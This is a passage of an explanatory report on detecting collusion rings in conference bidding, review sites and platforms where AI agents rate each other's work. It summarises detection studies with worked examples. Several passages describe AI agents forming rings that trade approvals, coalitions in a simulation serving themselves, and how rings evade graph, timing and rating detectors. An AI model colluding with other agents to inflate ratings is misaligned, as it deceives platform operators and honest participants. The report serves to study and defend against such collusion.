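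**TellTail** measures how unusual a group's link count is for its size. It compares the count with what would be expected if all the links were rewired at random while every agent kept the same number of links. It then uses a statistical distribution for extreme values to judge how surprising the excess is. Its designers argue that other scores tend to favour large groups.

TellTail works on links without a direction, so Jecmen and colleagues gave it only the pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers. A ring whose favours run in a cycle would not appear in the resulting graph.

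### Peeling a graph of eight agents

Greedy peeling is a common shortcut for finding a group with a high score. It starts with everyone, removes the agent with the fewest arrows, and repeats until nobody is left. It then returns the highest-scoring group found along the way.

Here is an invented graph in which A, B, C and D form a complete ring:

```
A, B, C, D    all 12 arrows between them
A ⇄ E    E ⇄ F    F → B    G → F    G → C    H → G    H → D
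```

H has two arrows, the fewest of anyone, so it goes first. That leaves G with two, and so on:

| Agents left | Arrows | Arrows per agent | Edge surplus | Next to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F G H | 21 | 2.63 | 2.3 | H |
| A B C D E F G | 19 | 2.71 | 5.0 | G |
| A B C D E F | 17 | 2.83 | 7.0 | F |
| A B C D E | 14 | 2.80 | 7.3 | E |
| A B C D | 12 | **3.00** | **8.0** | any |
| three of the ring | 6 | 2.00 | 4.0 | any |

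Both scores are highest for the ring, but a small change makes them highest for a group that includes an innocent agent. Suppose E and B also approve each other, which adds two arrows. The group A, B, C, D and E then has 16 arrows, or 3.2 per agent, and an edge surplus of 9.3. Both scores are higher than the ring's, so peeling returns all five agents, even though E's only connection to the ring is exchanging approvals with two of its four members.

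### Planting rings in two sets of bids

Jecmen and colleagues tested these methods on two datasets. One comes from the 2021 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The other uses papers and authors from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus (S2ORC), a large collection of academic papers.

| | AAMAS | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 526 | 2,446 |
| Reviewers | 596 | 2,483 |
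| Reviewers who wrote a paper | 398 | 984 |
| Bids | real | synthetic, modelled on a 2016 conference |
| Authorship | guessed from conflicts of interest | real |
| Text similarity | synthetic | real |

Neither dataset is a complete record of a real conference, because no conference has published both its bids and its papers' authorship. The researchers assumed that everyone in the data was honest. AAMAS reviewers could opt out of the data release, and the researchers expected any real colluders to have done so.

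For each combination of size and density, they asked:

- Do honest groups like this already exist?
- Can the algorithms find an injected ring like this?
- How often does such a ring get its members assigned to each other's papers?

To inject a ring, they picked between 2 and 34 authors at random and added arrows between them until the group reached the chosen density. They did this 50 times for each setting and measured how well each algorithm's output matched the true ring, using the overlap

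(reviewers in both groups)/(reviewers in either group).

If the ring has ten members and an algorithm returns 12 reviewers, seven of them colluders, the overlap is 7/15, or 47%.

They also ran everything with a second measure, bid density, which is the number of bids that group members placed on each other's papers divided by the number they could have placed. An arrow from A to B shows only that A bid on at least one of B's papers, while bid density also reflects how many A bid on. For this measure, they wrote their own version of the edge surplus that counts bids on papers instead of arrows between reviewers.

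### Rings of ten mostly escaped

The table gives the average overlap for complete rings. For the first three methods, every member bid on at least one paper by every other member. For the specialised method, every member bid on all the other members' papers, except where a conflict of interest prevented it.

| Method | 8 members | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAMAS** | | | | | |
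| Densest subgraph | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Quasi-clique (local search) | 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 45% |
| TellTail | 2% | 2% | 3% | 85% | 100% |
| Specialised quasi-clique | 6% | 31% | 52% | 57% | 71% |
| **S2ORC** | | | | | |
| Densest subgraph | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Quasi-clique (local search) | 1% | 3% | 27% | 69% | 100% |
| TellTail | 1% | 3% | 33% | 78% | 99% |
| Specialised quasi-clique | 0% | 0% | 3% | 9% | 15% |

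For ten colluders who all bid on each other's papers, the best result for any algorithm was 31% on AAMAS and 3% on S2ORC. FRAUDAR, which was built to catch fake reviews even when fraudsters also post ordinary ones, didn't do better for rings of ten on either dataset.

The 31% is an average over 50 trials with very different outcomes. Its standard error was 0.05, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.35. The algorithm probably recovered most of some rings and almost nothing of others, and an organiser with only one conference to examine wouldn't know which had happened.

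The methods did work on larger rings. On AAMAS, TellTail found complete rings of 18 or more every time, and rings of 22 with 80% of the arrows almost every time. With 60% of the arrows, it found no rings, even those with 34 members. One likely reason is that it used only mutual pairs. If 60% of the arrows are present at random, only about 0.6² = 36% of pairs are linked in both directions.

These thresholds are approximate. When Jecmen and colleagues changed the number of authors per paper on AAMAS and moved 15,000 bids on S2ORC, most results stayed similar, but three of the algorithms did moderately or very well on rings of 15 with at least 80% of the arrows. The preprint concluded that bids and authorship could not reveal rings effectively, but the final version of the paper, published in December 2024, limits its conclusion to popular existing algorithms.

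### What the rings gained

To measure how much the colluders benefited, the researchers ran the paper assignment with the altered bids. Each paper got three reviewers, each reviewer got at most six papers, and a bid doubled the score for a match.

On AAMAS, in rings of 16 with a bid density of 0.8, 30% of members' papers were assigned a reviewer from the ring, and 54% of members had at least one paper reviewed by a partner. If the conference had picked three reviewers for each paper at random, only about 7% of members' papers would have had one of the 15 partners as a reviewer. On S2ORC, the figures were 24% of papers and 35% of members, which match the results for rings of 14 with an edge density of 0.9.

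Jecmen and colleagues call these rings undetected, meaning only that no algorithm found them reliably. At the same settings, the best average overlap was 53% on AAMAS and 32% on S2ORC. Weaker rings are clearer examples of undetected rings. On AAMAS, rings of ten with a bid density of 0.8 reached 21% of their papers, and the best overlap was 10%. On S2ORC, rings of 14 with an edge density of 0.8 reached 22%, and the best overlap was 6%.

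Pairs gained much less. Two reviewers who bid on each other's papers were assigned only 3–4% of them. This is probably because the researchers paired reviewers at random, so the two usually worked on different topics, and doubling a low score often isn't enough to get the assignment. Real partners can choose each other, as the simulated colluders in *CABAL* did. They formed rings with reviewers in their own area and more than doubled the rate at which they got their partners' papers.

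### Honest groups can be as dense as a ring

Reviewers with the same specialism want to read each other's work, so their bids form dense groups without any agreement. Jecmen and colleagues counted these groups among the honest authors:

| Share of arrows present | 4 reviewers | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAS, all | 455 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| AAMAS, at least 90% | 3,608 | 1,412 | 881 | 12 |
| AAMAS, at least 80% | 16,000 | 71,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
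| S2ORC, all | 1,234 | 520 | 54 | 0 |
| S2ORC, at least 90% | 4,225 | 4,679 | 9,596 | 4,597 |

Some of the larger counts may be minimums, because the researchers stopped any count that took more than 24 hours. Many of the groups also overlap, since one dense group of 12 contains 66 groups of ten. Still, a ring of ten AAMAS reviewers with 80% of the possible arrows would be one of at least 300,000 similar groups, and even better software couldn't pick it out by size and density alone.

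Pairs are the hardest groups to detect. In the AAMAS bidding data, 1,113 pairs of honest authors had bid on each other's papers, so a colluding pair wouldn't stand out.

Shared authorship adds to the problem, because a bid on a paper with three authors creates three arrows, one to each of them. The same would happen on a platform where AI agents produce work together, since one approval of a joint product would count as an endorsement of every agent involved.

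### The algorithms also missed rings that stood out

In the AAMAS data, no honest group of seven or more had every possible arrow. Complete rings of eight, ten or twelve were therefore unlike anything in the honest data, yet the standard methods missed nearly all of them. Jecmen and colleagues found that in most failures the algorithms had returned a much sparser group instead. When the ring was a complete group of 12, TellTail returned groups with 57% of their possible arrows on average, and the densest-subgraph method returned groups with 11%.

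The densest-subgraph search failed because a large part of an ordinary conference has more arrows per person than a small ring can have. On AAMAS, its overlap with complete rings of 34 was 10%. If it included the whole ring, it must have returned about 340 reviewers, more than half of the conference. With 12% of the possible arrows, a group that size has roughly 40 arrows per reviewer, while a complete ring of 34 has 33 and a ring of ten has nine.

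Edge surplus has a milder version of the same fault. A group of 30 honest reviewers with half of the possible arrows between them has a surplus of 435 − 290 = 145, while a complete ring of ten has 60. A complete ring would need 16 members to have a larger surplus than the honest group.

The problem was fairly clearly the score rather than the search. The quasi-clique results in the table come from a single starting group that earlier researchers recommended. When Jecmen and colleagues added ten random starting groups and kept the result with the highest surplus, the algorithm often found groups with a higher surplus but fewer colluders. For complete rings of 20 on AAMAS, the average overlap fell from 45% to 5%.

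Some of the missed rings, then, are detectable in principle. The exhaustive count of honest groups on AAMAS found no complete group of more than six, so it would have exposed a complete ring of ten. But an organiser would first need to know that limit, which depends on the conference. On S2ORC, some complete honest groups had nine members. The colluders could also leave out a few bids. A ring of ten with 81 of its 90 arrows would no longer stand out from honest groups on either dataset.

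S2ORC also includes a case where better search wouldn't have helped. When the injected ring was small or incomplete, TellTail often found a group that was truly dense, with 84% of the possible arrows, but made up of honest reviewers.

### How realistic the rings were

All the results above come from rings that researchers injected into data they assumed to be honest. This method has some support from an earlier mock conference, in which Jecmen and others asked participants to act as colluders. The participants' most common strategies also involved dense bidding on each other's papers.

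Picking the colluders at random is harder to defend. In the public posts that Xing and Brian studied, people looking for partners sorted themselves by subject area, since a reviewer can't plausibly ask for a paper in an unrelated field. So a real ring would be surrounded by honest specialists who also bid on its members' papers. This would probably make the ring harder to find, because the search would add innocent neighbours, as it did with E in the eight-agent example.

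*CABAL* tested detectors on rings built from reviewers with matching expertise, and honest reviewers' shared interests did make the rings harder to detect in the graph of positive bids. Using only the strongest bids gave high precision but found few of the colluders. Jecmen and colleagues had merged "yes" and "maybe" bids into one category, so their algorithms couldn't single out the strongest bids.

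They also left out text similarity because many conferences assign papers from bids alone or from bids and a rough subject match. Adding it would probably help detect their test rings, whose members were picked at random and would often be bidding outside their field. It would help less against real partners who had chosen each other for their expertise. A future test that adds text similarity but still picks colluders at random could therefore make detection look much easier than it is.

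The algorithms' input didn't include review scores either. A colluder who is assigned a partner's paper still has to give it a good review, and Rabinovitz and colleagues search for rings in those evaluations instead of in the bids.

Each test had one ring, and each algorithm returned one group. Jecmen and colleagues chose this design because a long list of weak suspects would be dangerous to act on. But a conference may have many small rings, and a method that returns one group will miss most of them even when it works. In Xing and Brian's simulation, where colluders also hid their bids among ordinary ones, no detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.322. That corresponds to an overlap of about 19%.

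### Ratings instead of bids

A bid only shows interest, so honest specialists can bid on all of each other's papers. In 121 groups of five at AAMAS, every member bid on work by every other member. Ratings should produce fewer such groups, because honest raters reject some of what they see. If five honest specialists judged each other's work every month and approved 60% of it, all 20 verdicts would be approvals with probability 0.6²⁰, or about one month in 27,000. Ratings lose this advantage if the work is very good. At an approval rate of 95%, all 20 verdicts would be approvals in more than a third of months.

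AI agents can also judge so much work that density no longer distinguishes rings from honest groups. Suppose every agent judges every other agent once a month, and the graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the first has approved the second's work at least once. After five months, honest agents who approve 60% of the work they judge will have 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99% of the possible arrows, and every group on the platform will look like a ring. The platform would have to use approval rates or a graph that is reset each month.

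Where the platform assigns the work, as in the example with 60 agents, density has the opposite problem. There, the ring of five has an edge density of only about 0.20 in an average month. The edge surplus can allow for this if it uses the opportunity set:

f(S) = approvals inside the group − 0.6 × verdicts inside the group.

Over a year, the ring would have about 49 verdicts, all of them approvals, and a surplus of about 19.5. That still isn't enough to find it. A random group of 30 honest agents has about 2,120 verdicts in a year, and its number of approvals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 23. Roughly one in five such groups would have a larger surplus than the ring, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 30 of the 55 honest agents.

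Dividing the surplus by its standard deviation removes most of this bias towards large groups. A surplus of 19.5 is then 5.7 standard deviations for the ring but 0.9 for the group of 30. TellTail uses a similar idea, and an operator who uses any of these searches on ratings should start with a score of this kind. The ring's 49 approvals in a row would also pass the correction for searching every group of five, which required 37, but five honest agents whose work is unusually good could pass it too.

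## Using timing and shared behaviour, as review sites do

Shopping sites and social networks have much more data on organised approval than any conference does, but the groups they usually face aren't endorsement rings. In a fake-review group, sellers pay a pool of accounts to praise their products. Approval flows one way and money flows back:

```
fake-review group    R1, R2 and R3 each → P1, P2 and P3
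endorsement ring     A ⇄ B,  A ⇄ C,  B ⇄ C
```

The fake-review group has a reciprocity of zero, but it can be detected because the same accounts keep praising the same products. Members of a ring also share targets, but fewer, because no member approves its own work. In a complete ring of k members, any two have k − 2 targets in common, which is eight in a ring of ten, three in a ring of five and none in a pair. In a cycle, no two members approve the same agent. Methods that look for shared targets can therefore find large complete rings but not pairs or cycles.

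### Accounts that act in lockstep

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, describe a system that Facebook used to find accounts liking the same pages at about the same time. It looks for at least n accounts that all liked the same m pages, where the likes for each page fall within one time window. The windows for different pages can be months apart, so an attacker can't escape by waiting between jobs. The search works like this:

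1. Pick one like at random.
2. Find the other accounts that liked that page at about the same time.
3. Find other pages that many of these accounts also liked close together.
4. Keep the accounts that match most of those pages, adjust the time windows, and repeat from step 3.

The "most" in step 4 is a share ρ that the operator sets. The setting matters for rings because members don't rate themselves. In a complete ring of ten, each member approves nine of the ten, so the ring qualifies as ten raters with ten shared targets at ρ = 0.9. For a ring of five to qualify in the same way, ρ can be at most 0.8.

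Beutel and colleagues illustrate the method with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. An attacker who adds likes one page at a time can use every account on the first four pages, but only 19 accounts per week on each further page. A ring of five accounts would be too small to detect, and limits low enough to catch it would also catch many honest groups with similar interests.

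Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters that the system had caught and found deceit behind all of them, but only five consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced 13, and the remaining four came from other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Many of the accounts acting in lockstep therefore probably belonged to victims. AI agents that share a compromised tool could show the same pattern.

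Beutel and colleagues planted 20 attacks in synthetic data to measure how much the search misses. One run found nearly all the attackers in large attacks and flagged no innocent accounts, but it often missed attacks of 50 accounts on 25 pages, the smallest that met its limits.

### A lockstep score for two raters

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, present a related system, SynchroTrap, that starts from pairs of accounts. Two actions match if they have the same target and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is

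matches/(first account's actions + second account's actions − matches).

Here is an invented week for A and B, who belong to a ring with C, D and E:

| Whose work | A approved it | B approved it | Match within an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Mon 09:05 | Mon 09:40 | yes |
| D | Mon 14:10 | Mon 14:20 | yes |
| E | Tue 11:00 | Tue 16:30 | no |
| F (outsider) | Wed 10:00 | – | no |
| G (outsider) | – | Thu 12:00 | no |
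| B | Tue 09:00 | – | no |
| A | – | Tue 09:02 | no |

Each made five approvals and two of them match, so the score is 2/(5 + 5 − 2) = 0.25. With a six-hour window, the approvals of E's work match as well, and the score rises to 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

The last two rows are the approvals A and B gave each other, two minutes apart. They are the clearest sign of a trade, but they lower the score because A and B approved different targets. Without them, the score would be 2/(4 + 4 − 2) ≈ 0.33. A search for rings that uses this score should leave out mutual approvals and count them separately.

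SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a group. If A is similar to B and B to C, it puts all three in the same group, even if A and C have nothing in common. It can match actions by internet address as well as by target, which catches accounts run from the same few machines.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples by hand and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts as malicious in each of the five uses, which included page likes, follows and logins. Those figures measure precision, but not how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed. The campaigns averaged roughly 1,900 accounts, and that many accounts are much less likely than a group of five to act together by coincidence.

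### Scoring groups of reviewers

In *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012) worked with much smaller groups. They searched 109,518 Amazon reviews for every set of two or more reviewers who had reviewed at least three of the same products. They found 7,052 candidate groups, many of them coincidental, since plenty of people review the same popular products.

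They then scored each group on eight signals. Three of them are:

- **Timing:** 1 − (time between the group's first and last review of a product)/τ, or zero if the reviews are more than τ apart. Mukherjee and colleagues estimated τ at 2.87 months.
- **Rating deviation:** the difference between the group's average rating of a product and everyone else's, divided by 4, the largest difference possible on a five-star scale.
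- **Text similarity:** the average cosine similarity between members' reviews of a product, which is 1 for reviews that use the same words in the same proportions and 0 for reviews with no words in common.

A group's score for each signal is its highest score on any one product. In one group, three reviewers gave five stars to the same three products within four days, which produced a timing score of about 0.95. None of their nine reviews looked deceptive on its own, and five had received only helpful votes from readers.

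To rank the groups, the researchers scored groups, members and products, and repeatedly updated each set of scores from the other two. A group becomes more suspicious if its members also belong to other suspicious groups, or if other suspicious groups reviewed the same products.

Eight employees of online shopping companies judged 2,431 of the groups. The ranking had an AUC of 0.93, meaning that it placed a group the judges considered fake above one they didn't 93% of the time. The best standard method reached 0.86, and models that used only the wording of the reviews reached at most 0.72. But the judges had received a list of warning signs that included reviews posted close together, so the 0.93 partly measures agreement between two similar sets of rules.

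Rating deviation is the most useful of these signals for detecting a ring because it compares the group's ratings with other raters' ratings of the same work. It only works if others have rated that work. When a product had no other reviewers, Mukherjee and colleagues set the average for others to zero, which gives a five-star group the maximum deviation. A platform should treat such cases as missing data. Otherwise, if only two agents can check Finnish contracts, they will look like a ring because no one else has rated the same work.

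### Spreading suspicion to partners

If an investigator already suspects some accounts, the accounts that trade with them deserve a closer look. Pandit, Chau and colleagues (2007), in *NetProbe*, applied this idea to auction fraud using belief propagation. Their earlier work suggested that fraudsters avoid forming cliques, perhaps because one fraud would expose every account in the clique. Fraudsters instead keep fraud accounts, which eventually cheat a buyer, and accomplice accounts, which trade normally with honest users and give the fraud accounts good feedback. When the site closes a fraud account, the accomplices support the next one.

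Pandit and colleagues turned this into a table of probabilities:

| If a partner is | Fraud account | Accomplice | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fraud account | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| an accomplice | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| honest | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

Every account starts with an equal chance of being fraud, accomplice or honest. Each partner then sends it a message containing probabilities for the account, calculated from the partner's own current probabilities using the table. The account multiplies these messages together, rescales the results to add up to 1, and sends new messages to its partners. This repeats until the probabilities stop changing. For example, an account with two partners that are certainly accomplices gets 0.5² = 0.25 for fraud, 0.1² = 0.01 for accomplice and 0.4² = 0.16 for honest. After rescaling, it has about a 60% chance of being a fraud account.

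The method had over 90% precision and recall on synthetic networks of up to 7,000 users. Pandit and colleagues also ran it on records of about 66,000 eBay users and describe it as highly effective at exposing hidden networks of fraudsters.

The table above would mislabel members of a ring. If two members were marked as known fraud accounts, a third who traded approvals with both would get a 99% probability of being an accomplice. A table for rings needs only two types, colluding and honest, and should assume that colluders mostly exchange approvals with other colluders.

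Such a table can also make innocent partners look guilty. Suppose it gives anyone who exchanges approvals with a colluder a 70% chance of colluding. An honest agent that has exchanged approvals with two known colluders then gets a probability of 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%, assuming even odds at the start. Starting from the true share of colluders on the platform, five in 60, lowers this to about 33%. The result depends heavily on the 70% figure and the starting share, both of which an operator would mostly have to guess.

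### Amazon sellers seen buying reviews

Most of these studies relied on expert judgement or planted attacks. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, had better evidence because they watched sellers recruit paid reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. The researchers tracked about 23 groups a day, averaging 16,000 members each, and research assistants randomly sampled roughly 1,500 products from the posts. For comparison, the researchers added 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

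They linked two products if the same person had reviewed both, and calculated four network features for each product. The two most useful were the clustering coefficient, which is the share of a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other, and eigenvector centrality, which is high for products linked to other well-connected products. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest:

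| Features | AUC | Review buyers flagged | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network features work because products with honest reviews get them from millions of customers, while sellers who buy reviews share a much smaller pool of reviewers. A seller can ask for different wording or slower posting, but finding reviewers outside that pool costs more. The study may overstate the effect, since all the sellers known to have bought reviews came from the same few Facebook groups, so they were especially likely to share reviewers.

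The false positive rates are high for a site that wants to punish anyone based on these flags. If 5% of products bought reviews, only about 27% of the products flagged by the full model would have bought them. Some of the comparison products may have bought reviews without the researchers seeing it, in which case the true false positive rate is lower.

He and colleagues also tried the approach without labels, on about 65,000 home and kitchen products. They sorted the products into 20 clusters, two of which contained 3.4% of the products and about 70% of the suspected buyers. But their own classifier had identified the suspected buyers using many of the same features as the clustering, so this is weaker evidence than the first test.

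It is harder to frame an innocent agent for joining a ring than to frame a seller for buying reviews. If Amazon banned sellers for having fake reviews, a seller could buy some for a competitor, as He and colleagues warn. An attacker can't fake a reciprocal endorsement this way, because the accused agent has to return the endorsement itself. But an attacker could still make an honest agent look like part of a ring by approving its work, if that agent was likely to approve the attacker's work anyway.

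### Learned graphs and machine-written reviews

These detectors all predate 2025. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) builds on the finding about shared reviewers and aims to detect groups sooner. Thousands of products launch on Amazon every day, and a fake group can supply most of a new product's first reviews before there is much history to analyse. Waiting for three shared products, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, would miss a group on its first job. A platform where operators can create new agents in minutes has the same problem.

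The 2026 method uses graph learning, in which a model learns from data how to combine an account's features with those of its neighbours. Pandit and colleagues set their probability table by hand and suggested learning it automatically as future work. Learning from data avoids guessing such values but usually requires labelled examples, and a new platform for AI agents has no confirmed rings to learn from. A model trained on bought reviews would learn to detect one-way endorsements rather than reciprocal ones.

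Language models weaken the text signals. Mukherjee and colleagues expected fake reviewers to reuse their own text because writing a new review every time is tiring. A language model can write a hundred different reviews of the same product for almost nothing, so varied wording is no longer a sign of independent reviewers. Language models should weaken the network features less, as long as the reviews still have to come from a limited number of established accounts.

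### What each signal is worth for AI agents

**Acting at the same time** is weak evidence when agents run on a schedule. Suppose two honest agents wake on the hour and each independently approves five of the eight newest pieces of work. The most likely number of matches is three, which gives a lockstep score of 3/7 ≈ 0.43, higher than A and B's score with the one-hour window. Moltbook's half-hourly checklist would produce many such matches. A fairer test is whether two agents choose the same targets more often than others on the same schedule do.

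The absence of synchrony is even weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues suggest that human attackers act together because machines and labour cost money and customers set deadlines, such as a number of likes to be delivered within a few days. A ring of AI agents has no customer, and its members lose nothing by waiting unless the platform closes voting or pays out rewards on a particular date.

**A quickly returned approval** is ambiguous too. An agent that gets a notification of each approval may look at the approver's work and judge it within seconds, so speed alone doesn't show why it approved. A rise in B's approvals of A after A first approves B is more informative, and delaying the favour doesn't hide it. Suppose B approved six of ten pieces of A's work before A first approved B, and all of the next ten afterwards. If the 16 approvals had fallen at random among the 20 verdicts, the last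 ten would all be approvals about 4% of the time. A's work may have improved in the meantime, which other raters' verdicts would show. This test would miss agents that made a pact before their first verdict, because their approval rates wouldn't change.

**Similar text** is common among agents with the same instructions or underlying model, so similarity between two agents' comments is weak evidence of a ring. It is better to compare an agent's comments on its partners' work with its comments on similar work by outsiders. If the comments on partners' work are vaguer and more alike, the agent may be approving that work without reading it. Detailed comments don't show that its approvals are sound, because it can write a detailed comment and approve bad work anyway.

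**Shared raters** were the best signal on Amazon, but how well they work depends on the size of the platform. On the invented platform, with 60 agents and random assignment, any two honest agents have about a 56% chance of sharing at least one approver in a single month, so almost everyone is soon linked to everyone else. The signal is much stronger on a large open registry. The 80 promoter accounts on Base each rated ten agents, and they would stand out in any of these methods if those ten were largely the same for every account.

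## Measuring what a suspected group changes in the results

The methods so far look for unusual patterns in who approved whom, but Rabinovitz and colleagues test whether a suspected group's ratings affect who wins. They delete every rating the group gave, recalculate the winners, and check whether the group's own work does worse. The idea comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which measures a bidder's effect on the others by working out the result without that bidder. The test doesn't depend on mutual endorsements, so it can catch a cycle as well as a clique, but it needs a list of suspects.

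### Ten submissions and three suspects

In this invented contest, agents A to J each submit one piece of work, and each piece gets three scores out of ten. The four pieces with the highest average scores win. A, B and C are the suspected group. Winning averages are in bold.

| Work by | Scores from A, B or C | Scores from others | Average | Average without A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 5 | **8.3** | 5.0 |
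| B | 10 | 6, 5 | **7.0** | 5.5 |
| C | 9 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| D | 3 | 8, 8 | **6.3** | **8.0** |
| E | 4 | 7, 7 | 6.0 | **7.0** |
| F | 4 | 6, 6 | 5.3 | **6.0** |
| G | 3 | 5, 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| H | 4 | 4, 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| I | – | 7, 7, 6 | **6.7** | **6.7** |
| J | – | 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A and B win with the suspects' ratings included, and no suspect wins without them. The promotion measure is

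δ = 100 × (group's winners with its ratings − group's winners without them)/(all winners) = 100 × (2 − 0)/4 = 50.

The suppression measure adds up how far the group lowered everyone else's averages:

Δ = sum over outsiders' work of (average without the group's ratings − average with them).

Without the suspects' ratings, D, E, F, G and H would gain 1.67, 1.00, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.17 points respectively, and I and J would gain nothing. These gains add up to Δ = 4.0.

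The variance measure looks for disagreement over the group's own work, where partners' inflated scores clash with honest ones. For a piece of work with n scores,

variance = sum of (score − average)²/(n − 1),

and Σ² is the mean variance over the group's work. The variances for A, B and C are 8.3, 7.0 and 7.0, so Σ² = 7.4. The work of I and J, which no suspect scored, has variances of only 0.3 and 1.0. However, D's work also has a variance of 8.3, because a suspect marked it down. A, B and D together would score 7.9, more than the actual ring, so this measure can mistake a ring's victim for a member.

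Rabinovitz and colleagues then calculate all three measures for random groups of the same size and get a p-value for each from the formula given earlier. They flag a group if p is below 0.01.

If deleting the group's ratings leaves a piece of work with no scores, the researchers drop that work from the calculation, which could cause trouble on a platform with specialists. The two Finnish-contract agents from the earlier example are each other's only raters, so without their ratings neither has any work left in the contest. Taken literally, the formula then attributes all their wins to promotion. A platform should leave such work out of both counts.

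### Rings injected into two sets of reviews

Rabinovitz and colleagues injected rings into reviews from the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which had 2,594 submissions, 10,022 reviews and 859 accepted papers. The public data doesn't identify the reviewers, so they treated each submission as one reviewer and randomly assigned three or four reviews to each. They also used the DeepThought Peer Review (DPR) dataset, which has 172 submissions, 136 reviewers and 1,025 reviews. This dataset records who reviewed what and comes from an experiment with volunteers who had nothing to gain from colluding.

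The injected rings used seven strategies, shown here on a ten-point scale:

| Strategy | Scores for partners' work | Scores for outsiders' work |
|---|---|---|
| Full coordination | 8–10 | 3–4 |
| Promotion only | 8–10 | honest |
| Suppression only | honest | 3–4 |
| Mild bias | 1 point too high | 1 point too low |
| Stronger bias | 2 points too high | 2 points too low |
| Occasional | 8–10 half of the time | 3–4 half of the time |
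| Borderline | raises 4–6 to 8 | lowers 6–8 to 4 |

The researchers picked ring members at random and made each member 2.5 times as likely as chance to review a partner's paper. They ran every combination of size and strategy 50 times, with 200 random comparison groups each time. The approximate ring sizes at which each measure became reliable were:

| Measure | ICLR | DPR | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
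| Promotion | 50 | 40 | On DPR, suppression only and both kinds of bias |
| Suppression | 20 | 10 | Promotion only, at any size |
| Variance | 80 | never | On ICLR, every strategy except full coordination and promotion only |
| All three together | 20 | 25 | On DPR, a few subtle strategies until rings were larger |

The promotion measure can detect a ring that only marks down outsiders, because lower scores for competitors help the ring's papers win. The variance measure failed on DPR because ring members supplied so many of the scores on each other's work that there were few honest scores to differ from theirs.

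The combined result of 20 members on ICLR depends on suppression. Each reviewer wrote about 3.9 reviews, so a ring of 20 wrote about 77. Even with the 2.5-fold bias, the expected number of those reviews on partners' papers was only

77 × 2.5 × 20/2,594 ≈ 1.5.

The other 76 or so were chances to mark down outsiders. A ring of 50 had about nine reviews of partners' papers, which helps explain why the promotion measure needed rings of that size. An endorsement ring can rate outsiders honestly, and the suppression measure will never find one that does, so 50 is a better guide than 20 to how large such a ring must be before it can be detected.

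Rings with more control over assignments might be detectable at smaller sizes, but Rabinovitz and colleagues considered a bias of four or more unrealistic.

All three measures perform poorly when most of the work is good. In the checking game that Luo and colleagues studied, for example, agents' work was correct 87% of the time, so deleting the verdicts of an agent that approved everything would change few results.

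Checking only the overall quality of the results can also miss a ring. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions in their hospital simulation to help themselves without lowering the group's total score. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources succeeded, and the total was about as good as with honest agents. The promotion measure avoids this problem because it counts who wins rather than how good the winners are.

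### Searching for the group to remove

An organiser without named suspects has to find a group to test. Rabinovitz and colleagues search for one in five steps:

1. Convert each reviewer's research keywords and institutions into a list of numbers with a language model, so that similar reviewers have similar numbers.
2. Sort the 6,385 author profiles from ICLR into 79 clusters (√6,385 ≈ 79.9, rounded down).
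3. Score every cluster on each of the three measures, with a penalty for size, and keep the ten most suspicious clusters for each measure.
4. Add or remove one reviewer at a time, whichever improves the score most, until the gains become negligible. New members can come only from nearby clusters.
5. Take the best group for each measure and combine the three groups.

The combination can be everyone who appears in any of the three groups (the union), in at least two (the majority group), or in all three (the intersection). The researchers tested the search on fully coordinated rings of 2 to 150 members, with 20 runs for each size.

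| | Union | Majority group | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers returned | 150–200 | under 10 to about 50 | under 15 |
| Recall | about 80% | about 20% | very low |
| Precision | levels off near 55% | over 90% for larger rings | varies widely |
| Ring size at which every run was significant | about 30 | about 120 | none (60% of runs at best) |

The union's precision of about 55% can't apply to small rings. If a union of 150 reviewers includes eight of a ring's ten members, its precision is 8/150, or about 5%. A significant result for the union may show that something is wrong within the group, but it would be a poor reason to suspect any one reviewer.

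The test also made the rings easier to find than real ones might be. The researchers built each ring from reviewers who were close together on a map based on keywords and institutions, and the search used almost the same map. Partners who met through public posts, or who wrote misleading profiles, could be far apart on that map. AI agents would need a different map. An operator could build one from the agents' instructions or types of task, but nobody has shown that rings of agents would cluster on it.

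The search still worked when there were several rings at once. When the researchers split 150 colluders into rings of different sizes, the union contained 40–80% of them. The majority group found fewer colluders when the largest ring had under 50 members, although over 70% of the group's members were colluding.

### Whether false positives stay below 1%

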